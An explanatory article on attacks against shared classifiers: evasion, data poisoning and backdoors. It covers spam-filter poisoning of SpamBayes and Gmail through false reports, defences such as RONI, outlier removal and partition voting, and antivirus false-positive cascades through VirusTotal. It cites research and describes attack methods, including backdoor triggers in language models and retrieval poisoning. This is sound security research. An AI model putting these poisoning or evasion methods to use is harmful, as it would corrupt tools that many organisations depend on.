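# Data Poisoning and Adversarial Manipulation of Widely Shared Classifiers and Analytic Tools

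## Shared classifiers and the two ways to mislead them

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to a category. Spam filters sort email into wanted and unwanted, malware detectors sort files into harmless and harmful, and face recognition services match a photograph to a name or report no match. Many organisations buy a classifier, rent one over the internet or download one free, so a single product can make the same decision for many companies and government offices. An adversary who finds where that product errs can exploit the errors against all of them.

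Researchers call the study of attacks that mislead classifiers adversarial machine learning. Evasion, the older concern for people who run spam filters, means changing an input so that a trained classifier misjudges it. The changed input is called an adversarial example. Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker plants material in the training data so that the classifier learns the error the attacker wants.

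### Training a classifier, or borrowing one

Most classifiers convert an item into a list of numbers, called features, before labeling it. Features record attributes such as how often a word occurs in a message or whether a program asks to read the user's contacts. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) defines a classifier as a function h : X → Y that takes an item written as features (x₁, …, xₙ) and returns a label from the set Y. The simplest classifiers multiply each feature by a weight, add the results into a score and compare the score with a threshold. Items that score exactly at the threshold make up the decision boundary.

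Engineers gather examples, label each one ("spam" or "not spam") and run a learning algorithm that adjusts the classifier's weights until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. The remaining mismatch is called the loss. People usually supply the labels for pictures. For software, as Suciu and colleagues point out, developers may take the labels from VirusTotal, a service that shows the verdicts of many antivirus products on a file, and a classifier trained that way can inherit the mistakes of other classifiers.

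All this costs money, and *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, attributes much of the exposure to that cost. Organisations that cannot afford to collect and label their own data take it from outside sources they cannot vouch for. Others download someone else's trained model and adjust only its last stage, a process called fine-tuning. Others hand the whole job to an outside firm, and can measure the finished model's accuracy but never learn what data went into it. Subscribers to a finished product usually see neither the data nor the model.

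Models are now shared on a very large scale. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, count more than 250 million downloads of the top four models on Hugging Face, a site where developers exchange models and datasets. Sharing makes economic sense because one supplier can spread the cost of training over all its customers, but an attacker who corrupts a shared model can likewise spread the cost of the attack over everyone who uses it.

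### Evasion: changing the item

Take an invented mail filter with three features and a rule that blocks any message scoring 5 or more.

| Feature | Weight | Original message | Disguised message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases typical of fraud | +2 | 2 | 2 |
| Links to newly registered websites | +3 | 1 | 1 |
| Words typical of office correspondence | −0.5 | 0 | 5 |
| **Score** | | **7 (blocked)** | **4.5 (delivered)** |

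The disguised message still contains its link and fraudulent phrases. With four office words, it would have scored exactly 5 and the filter would have blocked it, but the fifth word gets it through. Huang, Joseph and colleagues call this the good word attack in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2011). They report that spammers facing real filters mostly either add such words or disguise the words that give them away.

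Deleting the link would also have worked, since the score would have dropped to 4, but a fraud without its link earns nothing. So the attacker wants the cheapest change that passes. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, wrote that search down for images, in the form that later work has mostly followed:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

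Here x is the original image as a list of m pixel brightnesses between 0 and 1, f is the classifier, l is the label the attacker wants, and r is the list of changes to the pixels. The ordinary length of r, written ‖r‖₂, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The goal is to find the smallest change that yields the chosen label and still leaves a valid image.

For a linear score, the smallest change that reaches the boundary can be calculated exactly. The attacker shifts every feature in proportion to its weight, and the distance to the boundary is the surplus score divided by the length of the weight vector. In the mail example, that distance is (7 − 5) / √(2² + 3² + 0.5²), or about 0.55. But reaching the boundary this way would take 0.3 fewer fraudulent phrases, 0.45 fewer links and 0.08 more office words, and no such message exists. Mail and software mostly can't be changed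 by such small amounts, though pixels can. Huang and colleagues make this point about attacks on real systems in general, noting that the attacker has to send an actual email and that some combinations of features may not correspond to any email. For a spammer, the number of added words is a better measure of effort than ‖r‖₂.

The method worked well on images. Neural networks pass the features through many layers of weights, so the problem has no exact solution, and Szegedy and colleagues approximated one numerically. For every image they tried, on every network they studied, they found a near-identical image that the network got wrong. In one set of altered photographs, the network classified every image as "ostrich", although the average change was about 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 brightness scale. On handwritten digits, a classifier was still right about half the time after random noise had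 made the digits barely readable to people, while directed changes roughly a sixteenth that size brought its accuracy to zero. Linear classifiers have the same weakness, as *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) points out and the mail filter illustrates, although it was common at first to blame deep networks.

Criminals seldom use mathematical optimisation to fool a classifier. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current edition of a taxonomy of these attacks maintained by the US standards agency NIST, describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages. Among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers identified 100 adversarial examples, whose makers had cropped, masked or blurred images without any optimisation. Suppliers cannot easily fix this weakness. Vassilev and colleagues report that one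 team broke 13 published defences in a single paper, and they still regard building a classifier that resists evasion without losing accuracy as an open problem.

### Poisoning: changing what the classifier learns

Poisoning would leave the fraudulent message alone and change the filter. If the weight on new links fell from 3 to 0.5, the original message would score 4.5 and pass with no disguise. The attacker cannot reach that weight directly. What the attacker can reach is some of the examples from which the learning algorithm computes it, and this gives the problem two levels, one inside the other. In slightly simplified form, Cinà and colleagues write it as:

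maximise over δ ∈ Δ: L(V, M, θ\*)

where θ\* minimises over θ: ℒ(D ∪ Dₚ(δ), M, θ)

The lower line describes the victim, who fits the model M to the clean training data D and the planted examples Dₚ, finding the weights θ\* that minimize the training loss ℒ. The upper line describes the attacker, who chooses the alterations δ to the planted examples, within a permitted range Δ, so that the fitted model does as badly as possible on a set V of clean test items. The attacker's task is laborious because it requires working out again what the victim would learn each time the attacker tries a different alteration.

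In one cruder method, an attacker who controls the labels mislabels some examples without changing their content. Mislabelling random examples does far less damage than mislabelling the optimal set would, but finding that set is computationally intractable.

The formula as it stands describes indiscriminate poisoning, also called availability poisoning, which degrades the classifier on all inputs. Cinà and colleagues illustrate it with a road-sign classifier. The planted examples rotate the classifier's decision boundary until stop signs fall on the speed-limit side. The attacker may want users to give up on the tool, as in one well-known attack on a word-counting spam filter. According to Vassilev and colleagues, routine measures of accuracy usually reveal this kind of poisoning.

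Targeted poisoning is harder to notice because the attacker wants the wrong verdict on only one or a few items and correct verdicts on everything else. Suciu and colleagues built such an attack, StingRay, and tested it on a reconstruction of an Android malware detector. They chose a malicious app that the detector would normally catch and added about ten of its features, such as the permissions it requests, to each of a number of harmless apps. A detector trained on these altered apps comes to associate the features with harmless software. They limited each attack to 425 planted apps, about half a percent of the training data.

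In this scheme, known as clean-label poisoning, the attacker does not assign any labels. It suits malware detection, where anyone may submit a file but someone else labels it. To test whether the planted apps would be labeled harmless, Suciu and colleagues built working apps of this kind and submitted them to VirusTotal. Among those made from apps that VirusTotal still rated harmless, 89 percent kept that rating.

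A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, a signal chosen by the attacker. In the first published example, from 2017, researchers put a small patch on some training images and changed their labels to a chosen category. The resulting classifier handled ordinary pictures normally but assigned anything bearing the patch to that category. The attacker must first plant the examples and later put the trigger on the item they want misclassified. The backdoor survives ordinary testing because test items do not contain the trigger. Fendley and colleagues show how backdoors spread to language models, where early triggers were meaningless strings such as "cf" and later ones can be a sentence structure. They also distinguish data poisoning from model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the training procedure and hands over a finished model, and anyone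 who downloads a model is exposed to both.

Cinà and colleagues cite evidence that companies fear poisoning more than any other attack on machine learning. But Vassilev and colleagues consider it hard to carry out, because the attacker needs some control over training. The cases they document outside laboratories all involve systems that kept learning from outsiders after release. The best known is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which the company withdrew in 2016 after less than a day of abuse from Twitter users. Shared tools often learn in this way too, because reports from many customers help improve them.

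### Sorting the attacks

Huang and colleagues sorted attacks along three axes. The first, influence, is whether the attacker alters the training (a causative attack) or only probes and exploits the finished classifier (an exploratory one). The second is the type of security violation. Harmful items pass in an integrity violation, so many verdicts are wrong in an availability violation that the tool becomes useless, and the classifier's answers leak confidential information in a privacy violation. The third, specificity, ranges from attacks on a single target to attacks that seek any error at all. The NIST taxonomy keeps the same violations and adds a list of what the attacker must control, such as training data, labels, source code, or just the ability to send queries.

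| Attack | What the attacker changes | Term in 2011 | NIST term, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | The item under judgment | Exploratory integrity attack | Evasion |
| Poisoning of everything | Training data | Causative availability attack, indiscriminate | Availability poisoning |
| Poisoning of chosen items | Training data | Causative attack, targeted | Targeted poisoning |
| Backdoor | Training data, later also the item | No separate term | Backdoor poisoning |

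Language models do not fit the scheme neatly, because many now use retrieval, which means they fetch documents when asked a question and base the answer on them. Someone who plants a false document where such a model will find it changes neither the training data nor the user's question. Vassilev and colleagues give this capability its own name, resource control.

### Access, copying and rehearsal

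An attacker with white-box access knows everything about a classifier, including its weights and training data. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see the outputs. NIST calls the levels of access in between gray-box.

With only black-box access, an attacker can evade a classifier and may be able to copy it. A spammer with a mailbox behind the invented filter could keep resending the message, adding one more office word each time, and the fifth attempt would get through. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries against image classifiers. If the mail filter also reported its scores, three messages, each containing a different feature, would reveal all three weights and give the spammer a copy of the filter, which is a simple case of model extraction. Large models are hard to copy exactly, but an attacker can settle for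 an imitation that gives much the same answers. Attackers often extract a model in order to run a white-box attack on the copy.

An attacker can evade a classifier even without a good copy of it. Huang and colleagues proved that for a broad family of classifiers, including linear ones, an attacker can find an item that passes with nearly the smallest possible changes, without reconstructing the boundary. The number of queries required grows only polynomially with the number of features, but they add that this may still be far too many when the features are hundreds of thousands of words. A real attacker, however, needs only an item whose changes are small enough for the attacker's purpose.

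Attackers who cannot query the target must rely on transferability, the tendency of an attack made against one model to work against another. They train a substitute model, develop an attack against it and try that attack on the target. This method is unreliable. In the digit experiments of Szegedy and colleagues, examples made for one model misled another between 2 and 87 percent of the time.

Suciu and colleagues studied what the unreliability depends on. Their FAIL model has four factors: the Features the attacker knows about, the learning Algorithm, the training examples (Instances), and the features the attacker can change (Leverage). They tested an established evasion attack on a classifier of handwritten digits, weakening the attacker in one respect at a time. An attacker with full knowledge succeeded about 80 percent of the time.

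| What the attacker lacked | Success on own copy | Success on the victim |
|---|---|---|
| 32% of the image (Features) | 67% | 3% |
| One layer of the network (Algorithm) | 99% | 10% |
| 30% of the training data (Instances) | 93% | 18% |

Testing badly misleads an attacker in this position, because almost every attack works in testing but almost none work in the field. The gap is wide, but results from one small network and one attack method cannot establish how commercial products behave.

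An attacker who can buy the same malware detector that a bank uses does not need a substitute, because they can test attacks on the same program the bank runs. If it runs on the attacker's own machine, they can test as often as they like without the supplier knowing. With an online service, the supplier has a record of the queries and can limit them or look for suspicious patterns, though Vassilev and colleagues warn that determined and well-funded attackers get around both measures.

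Suppliers can also keep some features secret. Suciu and colleagues note that commercial malware detectors commonly mix features that anyone can inspect with undisclosed ones, such as a file's reputation, and the 3 percent in the table suggests that hidden features can greatly hinder an attacker. Huang and colleagues advise against relying on this secrecy. They cite Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system's security should not rest on unrealistic expectations of secrecy, because it fails once the secret is out. Both positions seem partly right. A hidden feature delays attackers, but probably for less time when the product has a million customers, any of whom may be probing it.

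## Spam filters that learn from their users

Spammers keep changing their wording, so a spam filter has to keep learning, and it learns much of what it knows from its users. Messages that users mark as spam become examples of spam, and messages they move out of the spam folder become examples of legitimate mail. But anyone with an email account can send those users a message, so spammers supply a good part of the filter's training data.

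### How a word gets its score

SpamBayes, a free filter that people had downloaded more than 700,000 times by 2008, scores each word by how often it turns up in spam and in legitimate mail. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, give a formula that amounts to this:

P(w) = L·S(w) / (L·S(w) + S·L(w))

S and L are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training data, and S(w) and L(w) are the numbers of each that contain the word w. The result is the probability that a message containing w is spam, if spam and legitimate mail are equally likely to begin with.

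Suppose that "agenda" occurs in 10 of 1,000 spam messages and 100 of 1,000 legitimate ones:

(1,000 × 10) / (1,000 × 10 + 1,000 × 100) ≈ 0.09

The word counts strongly in a message's favour. Now a spammer sends 100 more messages containing "agenda", and the users mark them all as spam:

(1,000 × 110) / (1,000 × 110 + 1,100 × 100) = 0.5

"Agenda" now occurs in a tenth of the spam and a tenth of the legitimate mail, so the filter can't use it to tell them apart. Every label is correct because the 100 messages were spam.

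The scores of rare words change much faster. If a word has appeared in one legitimate message and no spam, ten planted messages raise its score from 0 to about 0.91, while the same ten would raise the score of "agenda" only from 0.09 to 0.17. SpamBayes dampens these jumps by pulling the scores of rare words toward a preset value, but the pull weakens with every message that contains the word. Huang and colleagues explain that rare words matter so much in email because most messages contain several, even though any particular one is unlikely to appear in tomorrow's mail. An attacker who poisons thousands of rare words will therefore affect nearly everyone.

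SpamBayes scores a whole message from 0 to 1 by combining the scores of up to 150 words, choosing those furthest from 0.5 and ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. By default, it labels a message legitimate up to 0.15, spam above 0.9, and "unsure" in between. Raising the score of "agenda" to 0.5 is therefore enough to help the spammer, because the word drops out of the calculation and legitimate messages lose a piece of evidence that they are legitimate.

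### Attacks on SpamBayes

*Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) examined an early claim by the mail security company Postini that the good word attack also did damage after the spam had got through. According to Postini, a user who corrected the filter's mistake would teach it to treat good words as signs of spam.

Nelson and colleagues made this side effect the purpose of the attack. They assumed an attacker who could write any text but not control the message headers, and whose messages always went into the training data as spam. In their dictionary attack, each message contains a huge list of ordinary words. They trained SpamBayes on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, from a public collection based on email from the energy company Enron. They added 101 attack messages, about 1 percent of the total, each containing 90,000 words common in Usenet discussion groups. The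 filter misclassified 36 percent of legitimate mail. A longer list from an English dictionary did less damage because it lacked the slang and misspellings that people use.

The 1 percent figure understates the effort because the attack messages are so long. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that when attack messages made up 2 percent of the mail, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original messages combined. A filter that did not learn from extremely long messages would stop this version of the attack, though an attacker could respond with shorter word lists.

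A spammer benefits indirectly from damaging a filter, when frustrated users turn it off and see the advertisements. A business rival might want to block one particular email. Nelson and colleagues imagine a contractor who wants to keep a customer from seeing a competitor's bid, and who sends the customer spam full of the names of the competitor, its products and its employees. They tested this focused attack on 20 target messages, using a mailbox of 5,000 messages. An attacker who guessed 30 percent of the target's words and sent several hundred messages changed the filter's classification of 60 percent of the targets. When the attacker guessed half the words and sent only 100 messages, the filter misclassified the target 32 percent of the time. The sample is small, but the attacker clearly doesn't need a copy of the bid.

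Nelson and colleagues considered an organisation that trains one filter on all its employees' mail, so attack messages sent to a few people would change how the filter sorts everyone's mail. Other tools that pool their users' data have the same weakness. *How to attack distributed machine learning via online training* (Kirichenko, Karpuk and Marchal, 2020) reports that one computer out of 247 could make suspicious events look ordinary to an intrusion detector that all 247 shared.

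### False reports to Gmail

In both SpamBayes attacks, users label the mail honestly. Huang and colleagues thought it unrealistic for an attacker to get spam into the training data as legitimate mail, since people have no reason to corrupt their own filter. They noted an exception for web-based mail services, where many users may be malicious and may mislabel messages on purpose.

Gmail is such a service. Kumaran, a Gmail product manager, writes in *Understanding Gmail's spam filters* that user feedback is key to the filtering and that the filters "learn from user actions". A spammer can therefore open accounts, send spam to them and report it as "not spam". If Gmail's filter only counted words, the earlier calculation would work in reverse, and 100 false reports would lower the spam score of a word found in 100 of 1,000 spam messages and 10 of 1,000 legitimate ones from 0.91 to 0.5.

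In *Attacks against machine learning*, an account from inside Google's anti-abuse work, Bursztein (2018) reports at least four large-scale attempts to skew Gmail's classifier between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Some of the most advanced spammer groups were reporting massive amounts of spam as not spam, and he describes such attempts as a regular occurrence. His account is good evidence that criminals attempt poisoning, but he does not give the number of reports or say how far any attempt succeeded, so it is weak evidence about whether poisoning works.

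Gmail is a harder target than SpamBayes. Bursztein describes a combination of a sender reputation system, a large linear classifier, a deep neural network and other techniques that he leaves unnamed. He also recommends three precautions for any filter that learns from reports:

- Limit how much of the training data can come from any small group of users or internet addresses.
- Run the new classifier alongside the old one on the same traffic and look for large changes.
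- Keep a fixed collection of known attacks and normal messages that every new version must classify correctly before release.

The limit on each user works only as well as the provider can tell users apart, and Bursztein himself describes busy black markets in accounts and internet addresses, which such limits helped create. The fixed collection of messages will catch a broad decline, but it could miss an attack aimed at a kind of message it doesn't include.

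False reports can also hurt innocent senders. Bursztein warns that attackers will turn any feedback mechanism against legitimate content, and advises providers never to impose a penalty based on reports alone. Reports still matter to senders, because Google's *Email sender guidelines*, in force since February 2024, require everyone who writes to Gmail users to keep their spam rate below 0.3 percent, or fewer than three complaints per thousand messages.

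Google does not seem to have published a later count of poisoning attempts. Its announcements since 2018 are mostly about catching more spam. 9to5Google reported that RETVec, a text-processing method designed to handle disguised spelling, had raised Gmail's spam detection rate by 38 percent over the baseline. In December 2024, Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* introduced a language model that blocks 20 percent more spam than before and reviews 1,000 times more user-reported spam each day. Reviewing that many reports could plausibly expose false ones, though Google presents the model as a way to find spam. Google may have deliberately chosen not to publish a newer count. Francisco Jáñez-Martino, who studies spam detection at the University of León, told the Daily Dot that companies that publish their filters give away clues about how to evade them.

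A malfunction in Gmail's spam filter on 24 January 2026 gave some idea of what a successful attack could do. TechRepublic's *Gmail Spam Filter Breakdown Affects 1.8B Users* (2026) reports that promotional mail flooded inboxes and legitimate messages set off false security warnings. Nobody reported an attack, but a poisoned filter would fail the same 1.8 billion people at once.

### Rejecting messages that make the filter worse

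The most direct defence is to test each message before learning from it. Nelson and colleagues call their version Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI. They train one filter on 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the candidate, then compare the two on 50 other messages whose labels they know. They do this with five random samples and discard the candidate if it makes the results much worse. The tiny training set makes the test sensitive, since a single message would barely change a filter trained on 10,000.

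RONI caught every dictionary attack message and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. Each attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages that the small filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. Huang and colleagues report that in a later test on 1,000 messages, the filter's accuracy on legitimate mail fell from 98 to 95 percent after RONI removed the messages it rejected, while its accuracy on spam rose from 80 to 87 percent. Many users would refuse that tradeoff, because losing a legitimate message is usually worse than receiving an extra advertisement.

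RONI fails completely against the focused attack because the competitor's bid hasn't arrived yet. Nothing like it is among the 50 test messages, so the poison appears harmless. The defence also requires test messages with trustworthy labels. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) points out that such data can be expensive or impossible to collect, and that a defender who had plenty of it could train on that alone.

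### Removing outliers

Outlier removal needs no trusted data. The defender assumes that poisoned examples look odd, measures how unusual each training example is, and removes the most unusual ones before training. A message containing 90,000 different words would be removed first.

Koh and colleagues tested five defences, each of which measures a message's oddness in a different way. The first two use the distance from the average spam or average legitimate message, one in all directions and the other only along the line that joins the two averages. The third flags messages that a preliminary classifier fits badly, the fourth flags those that break the general patterns of word use in the data, and the fifth flags those without close neighbours. Each defence discarded 5 percent of the spam and 5 percent of the legitimate mail. All five defeated the existing attacks that the team tried.

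Koh and colleagues then designed attacks to get past the defences. They placed the poison in tight clusters so that no planted example looked isolated. They proved that, for common linear classifiers, clustering essentially doesn't weaken the attack, because two distinct examples, one labelled spam and one labelled legitimate, can in principle do as much damage as a more varied set. They also limited their search to examples that the distance tests would accept. In the fastest version, they first chose a bad classifier for the defender to end up with, then found examples that would produce it.

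Adding about 124 poisoned examples to a set of 4,137 Enron messages, an increase of 3 percent, raised a spam filter's error rate from 3 to 24 percent, even with the most effective of five defences. For a classifier that separates positive from negative film reviews, the error rate rose from 12 to 29 percent. The fastest attack took 27 seconds to raise the spam filter's error rate to 17 percent.

These attackers had the clean training data, the training procedure and the test messages, and they chose the labels of their planted examples, which the attacker in the SpamBayes experiments could not do. Without the test messages, the strongest attack still produced 19 percent error. When the defender used a different training method from the one the attacker expected, the check for badly fitting messages greatly reduced the damage, though the other four defences still failed. These results apply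 only to linear classifiers, and some of those trained on other data were much harder to poison. Even so, the assumption behind outlier removal is false, because poisoned examples don't have to look unusual when the attacker can coordinate them.

### Training separate models and taking a vote

Partition voting limits the influence of poisoned items without trying to recognise them. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into k separate parts, trains one model on each, and has the models vote on every new input. A fixed formula assigns each item to a part based on its content, so adding or deleting one item affects exactly one model.

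Suppose a company trains 51 spam filters this way, and 40 of them classify a new message as legitimate while 11 classify it as spam. Each planted message can corrupt at most one filter, so 14 could change at most 14 votes. Even then, the new message would be judged legitimate by 26 to 25, but a fifteenth planted message could reverse the verdict. In general, the number of added or deleted training messages that a verdict is sure to withstand is half the gap between the two leading answers, rounded down, with a small correction for ties. Here, (40 − 11) / 2 = 14.5, which rounds down to 14. Altering an existing training message counts as two changes, a deletion and an addition.

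The guarantee holds whatever the planted messages contain and however much the attacker knows, so it covers the focused attack that RONI misses. The price is accuracy, because each model sees only a sliver of the data. Levine and Feizi measured this on handwritten digits and on small colour photographs:

| Task | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes survived by at least half the test images |
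|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (60,000 training images) | 1,200 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
| Digits | 3,000 | 50% | 93% | 509 |
| Photographs (50,000 training images) | 50 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| Photographs | 250 | 35% | 56% | 5 |

Voting works well for digits, which are easy to learn from a few examples. For photographs, adding models reduced both accuracy and protection, because poorly trained models disagree with one another and the gap between the leading answers shrinks. A variant that trains every model on all the images but only its own share of the labels did far better, and withstood 392 changed labels on the photographs with 89 percent accuracy. It assumes the attacker can tamper only with labels, so it does not help a mail provider, because spammers also write the messages.

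Even a unanimous vote of k models is guaranteed to hold against at most about k/2 changes to the training data. To guarantee a verdict against an attacker who supplies 1 percent of that data, the defender needs at least one model for every 50 messages, so each model must learn from only about 50. Against the 3 percent that Koh and colleagues used, each must learn from about 17. If the conjecture behind *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is correct, no other defence can improve on voting by more than a constant factor, provided the models that vote learn from as little data as possible. A provider the size of Gmail could train thousands of models on plenty of mail each, but the guarantee would then cover only thousands of planted messages, and the spammers Bursztein describes file false reports in bulk.

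## Antivirus companies, VirusTotal and false verdicts that spread

No antivirus company can examine every new file itself, so companies exchange files and look at each other's verdicts. If one company wrongly judges a harmless program malicious, the others can repeat the mistake, and so can anyone who trains a classifier on their verdicts.

### How companies share files and verdicts

Antivirus products recognise known malware mainly by signatures. A signature may be a telltale stretch of code or a hash, a short number computed from a file's contents and used to identify it. Companies write signatures for files they have already judged malicious, so they need a steady supply of new files to judge.

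Much of that supply comes through VirusTotal, which the Spanish firm Hispasec launched in 2004 and Google bought in 2012. Anyone can upload a file, and the site runs it through more than 70 engines (the detection programs inside antivirus products) and lists their verdicts. VirusTotal describes the original idea as a trade in which the uploader of a suspicious file gets a report and the antivirus companies get a new sample. Paying customers can also search the collection, according to VirusTotal's *How it works*. *Man Myth Malware Multi Scanning* (2011), a white paper from the Slovak antivirus company ESET, lists security firms among those who use the site to classify a file for the first time and share it with the rest of the industry.

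Most of this work is automatic because there are too many files to check by hand. Companies were already receiving tens of thousands a day in 2010. *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (Batchelder and Jia, 2013) describes the process at Microsoft, which could run from start to finish without anyone looking at a file. Software collected files from customers and other companies, analysed them, and looked up which other vendors detected them. It combined the results with each file's reputation to decide whether the file was malicious and which malware family it belonged to, and generated a signature. Reports from customers' computers (telemetry) then helped Microsoft spot false positives.

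Suppose company A mistakes a harmless file for malware. Company B trusts A and copies the verdict. Company C flags a file once two others have, so it flags this one too. Company D requires three and now has them. D has the strictest rule, but it still makes a false detection based only on A's mistake.

Some antivirus products agree because they share an engine or an owner. *MalDICT* (2023), a set of malware collections for researchers, identifies 11 products in its data that used the BitDefender engine to some degree, often alongside their own technology. Because of these ties, *ClarAVy* (2025), a tool that combines antivirus verdicts, counts matching verdicts from related products as a single vote.

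Companies also have a commercial reason to copy one another's verdicts. Magazines publish tests that score products on how much malware they detect, and a tester with hundreds of thousands of files can't check them all. According to Kaspersky's *On the way to better testing*, testers classified the unchecked files by where they came from and by how many products flagged them. A product that correctly didn't flag a harmless file would lose points if enough competitors had flagged that file.

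### Kaspersky's harmless files

Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, published that account to explain an experiment. A German computer magazine had run a similar experiment in 2009. It created a clean file, asked Kaspersky to add a false detection for it and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 scanners flagged the file as malicious.

Kaspersky repeated the test for journalists visiting Moscow in January 2010. Its staff created 20 clean files, added fake detections for ten of them, and uploaded all 20 again over the next few days. After ten days, up to 14 other companies were flagging the ten files. Kaspersky conceded that some of these detections probably came from aggressive heuristics, which are rules that flag a file for looking suspicious, but thought that copying had obviously influenced others. Kaspersky gave no figures for the ten files without fake detections,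 which could have helped separate the two causes because heuristics would have flagged both sets about equally often.

ESET's *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010) objected that the numbers didn't mean much. Several companies had flagged only one or two of the files, and one had merely called them suspicious, and only in its online scanner. A company might also copy a verdict temporarily and withdraw it once an analyst had looked at the file. ESET suspected that the experiment itself had done some lasting damage, because at least two products later flagged a trivial program built with the same compiler, the software that turns code into a runnable file. Perhaps a detection rule treated the compiler's output as a warning sign.

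The two companies also disagreed about how to fix the problem. Kaspersky wanted magazines to pay for better tests, while ESET wanted everyone to check files before classifying them. Soon afterwards, Kaspersky's *Cascading false positives*, a joint post by Magnus Kalkuhl of Kaspersky and David Harley of ESET, reported agreement on all major points and warned that false positives passing from vendor to vendor seriously biased comparative tests.

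In March 2010 Panda Security, a Spanish competitor, accidentally produced clearer evidence when it released a harmless file that let customers check whether their product could reach Panda's servers. Panda had set the servers to report the file as malicious so that customers would see a warning. Panda Security's *Automated false positives* lists the detections that followed on VirusTotal. On 20 March, Kaspersky's engine labelled the file as Bredolab, a real but unrelated malware family. Between 24 March and 15 May, another 22 engines flagged it, 14 of them under the name Bredolab.

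The name is better evidence of copying than the verdicts are. Many engines might independently flag the same file, but they would be unlikely to all assign it to the same wrong family. Two of them even reproduced the letters "djl" from the end of Kaspersky's label. Still, the 22 verdicts reflect fewer than 22 separate decisions, since three of the engines belonged to McAfee and two to Trend Micro. By 3 June Kaspersky had withdrawn its signature.

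Dr.Web, Kaspersky's main competitor in Russia, tried something similar. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that the company had sent slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory and had told the laboratory they were clean. Seven products flagged the files straight away. A week later about half of all products did, although Dr.Web itself never had.

### The crafted files of 2013

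In the 2010 experiments, a company had to publish a false detection before anyone could copy it. By 2013, someone outside the companies was provoking false detections. If an engine looks for a particular string of bytes, an attacker can put that string into a harmless file, where it does nothing, and the engine will flag the file.

Batchelder and Jia described two rounds of such files. In both, the sender uploaded them to VirusTotal through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from.

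| | 6 March to 12 April | From 29 April |
|---|---|---|
| Files | About 300 altered clean files | About 2,000 junk files |
| Contents | Fragments of antivirus signatures, placed inside ordinary software | Signature fragments, plus data intended to match another file's fingerprint |
| Assumed aim | To find weaknesses in how companies automate their decisions | To find weaknesses in the signatures themselves |
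| Effect | False positives at Microsoft and at a partner | A narrowly avoided false positive |

In the first round, Microsoft's system classified the altered files as disguised malware. It used the clean part of the file to generate a broad signature, meant to catch related files that nobody has seen yet, so the signature matched clean code. A Microsoft partner also had a false positive involving a copied signature.

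The second round exploited Microsoft signatures that identified a file by its CRC, a checksum designed to catch accidental copying errors. Different files can have the same CRC, and it is easy to build one file to match another. One junk file had the same CRC as a Trojan called Simda. Another had the same CRC as VisualBoyAdvance, a harmless program for playing old video games, so a CRC signature for that junk file would have flagged VisualBoyAdvance too.

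None of these files had ever been found on a real victim's computer, but many vendors passed them on and wrote signatures for them. Two reached the August test set of AV-Test, a German laboratory that rates antivirus products. Andreas Marx of AV-Test traced the route. Vendors give files to aggregators, which pass them to testers and other vendors. Testers sort the files they receive but ultimately trust the vendors. Any product that correctly ignored the two files risked a lower score, and Batchelder and Jia complained that this encouraged useless detections.

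They inferred the aims in the table from the files, and thought the sender was working toward a worse attack. It could combine both tricks by using real malware that had the same fingerprint as a chosen company's legitimate program and contained fragments that made trusted vendors flag it. An antivirus company would then automatically issue a signature that blocked the legitimate program on its customers' computers.

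At Microsoft, Batchelder and Jia searched the previous three months for signs that this had already happened and found six suspicious events, but nothing conclusive. They also checked whether anyone was sending false telemetry. About one in 100,000 of the computers that reported to Microsoft did so through Tor. Those computers seemed to be infected at four times the normal rate, but they sent junk reports at only a tenth of the usual rate. So somebody was deliberately probing the system and caused at least two false positives, but Microsoft could not show that anyone had used it for an attack.

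The company made several changes:

- Its software learned to recognise altered clean files, and signed them only with static signatures rather than broad ones.
- Signatures that had relied on a CRC now required a match on SHA-1, a much longer hash that is far harder to imitate.
- Its automated rules stopped giving a file "credit" for other vendors' detections.
- Its sample-sharing requirements now included a statement of where each file came from.

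The last two changes address the cascade itself, but a partner's statement of origin is only as reliable as the partner. Antivirus companies have presumably never stopped looking at their competitors' verdicts because ignoring them would mean giving up useful evidence.

In 2015, VirusTotal began marking files known to be clean. Under its "trusted source" project, large software makers supplied details of their own files. If an engine flagged one, VirusTotal told the antivirus vendor, left the detection out of the total and tagged the file when distributing it, so that other companies could ignore the verdict. In the first week, when Microsoft was the only participant, vendors corrected more than 6,000 false positives. Virus Bulletin's *VirusTotal project aims to remediate false positives* (2015) mentions a parallel industry effort called the Clean file Metadata eXchange. Such lists protect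 Windows and other widely used software well, but VirusTotal invited only very large developers to join. A small firm whose program is wrongly flagged still has to persuade the vendors to remove the detection.

### The accusation against Kaspersky

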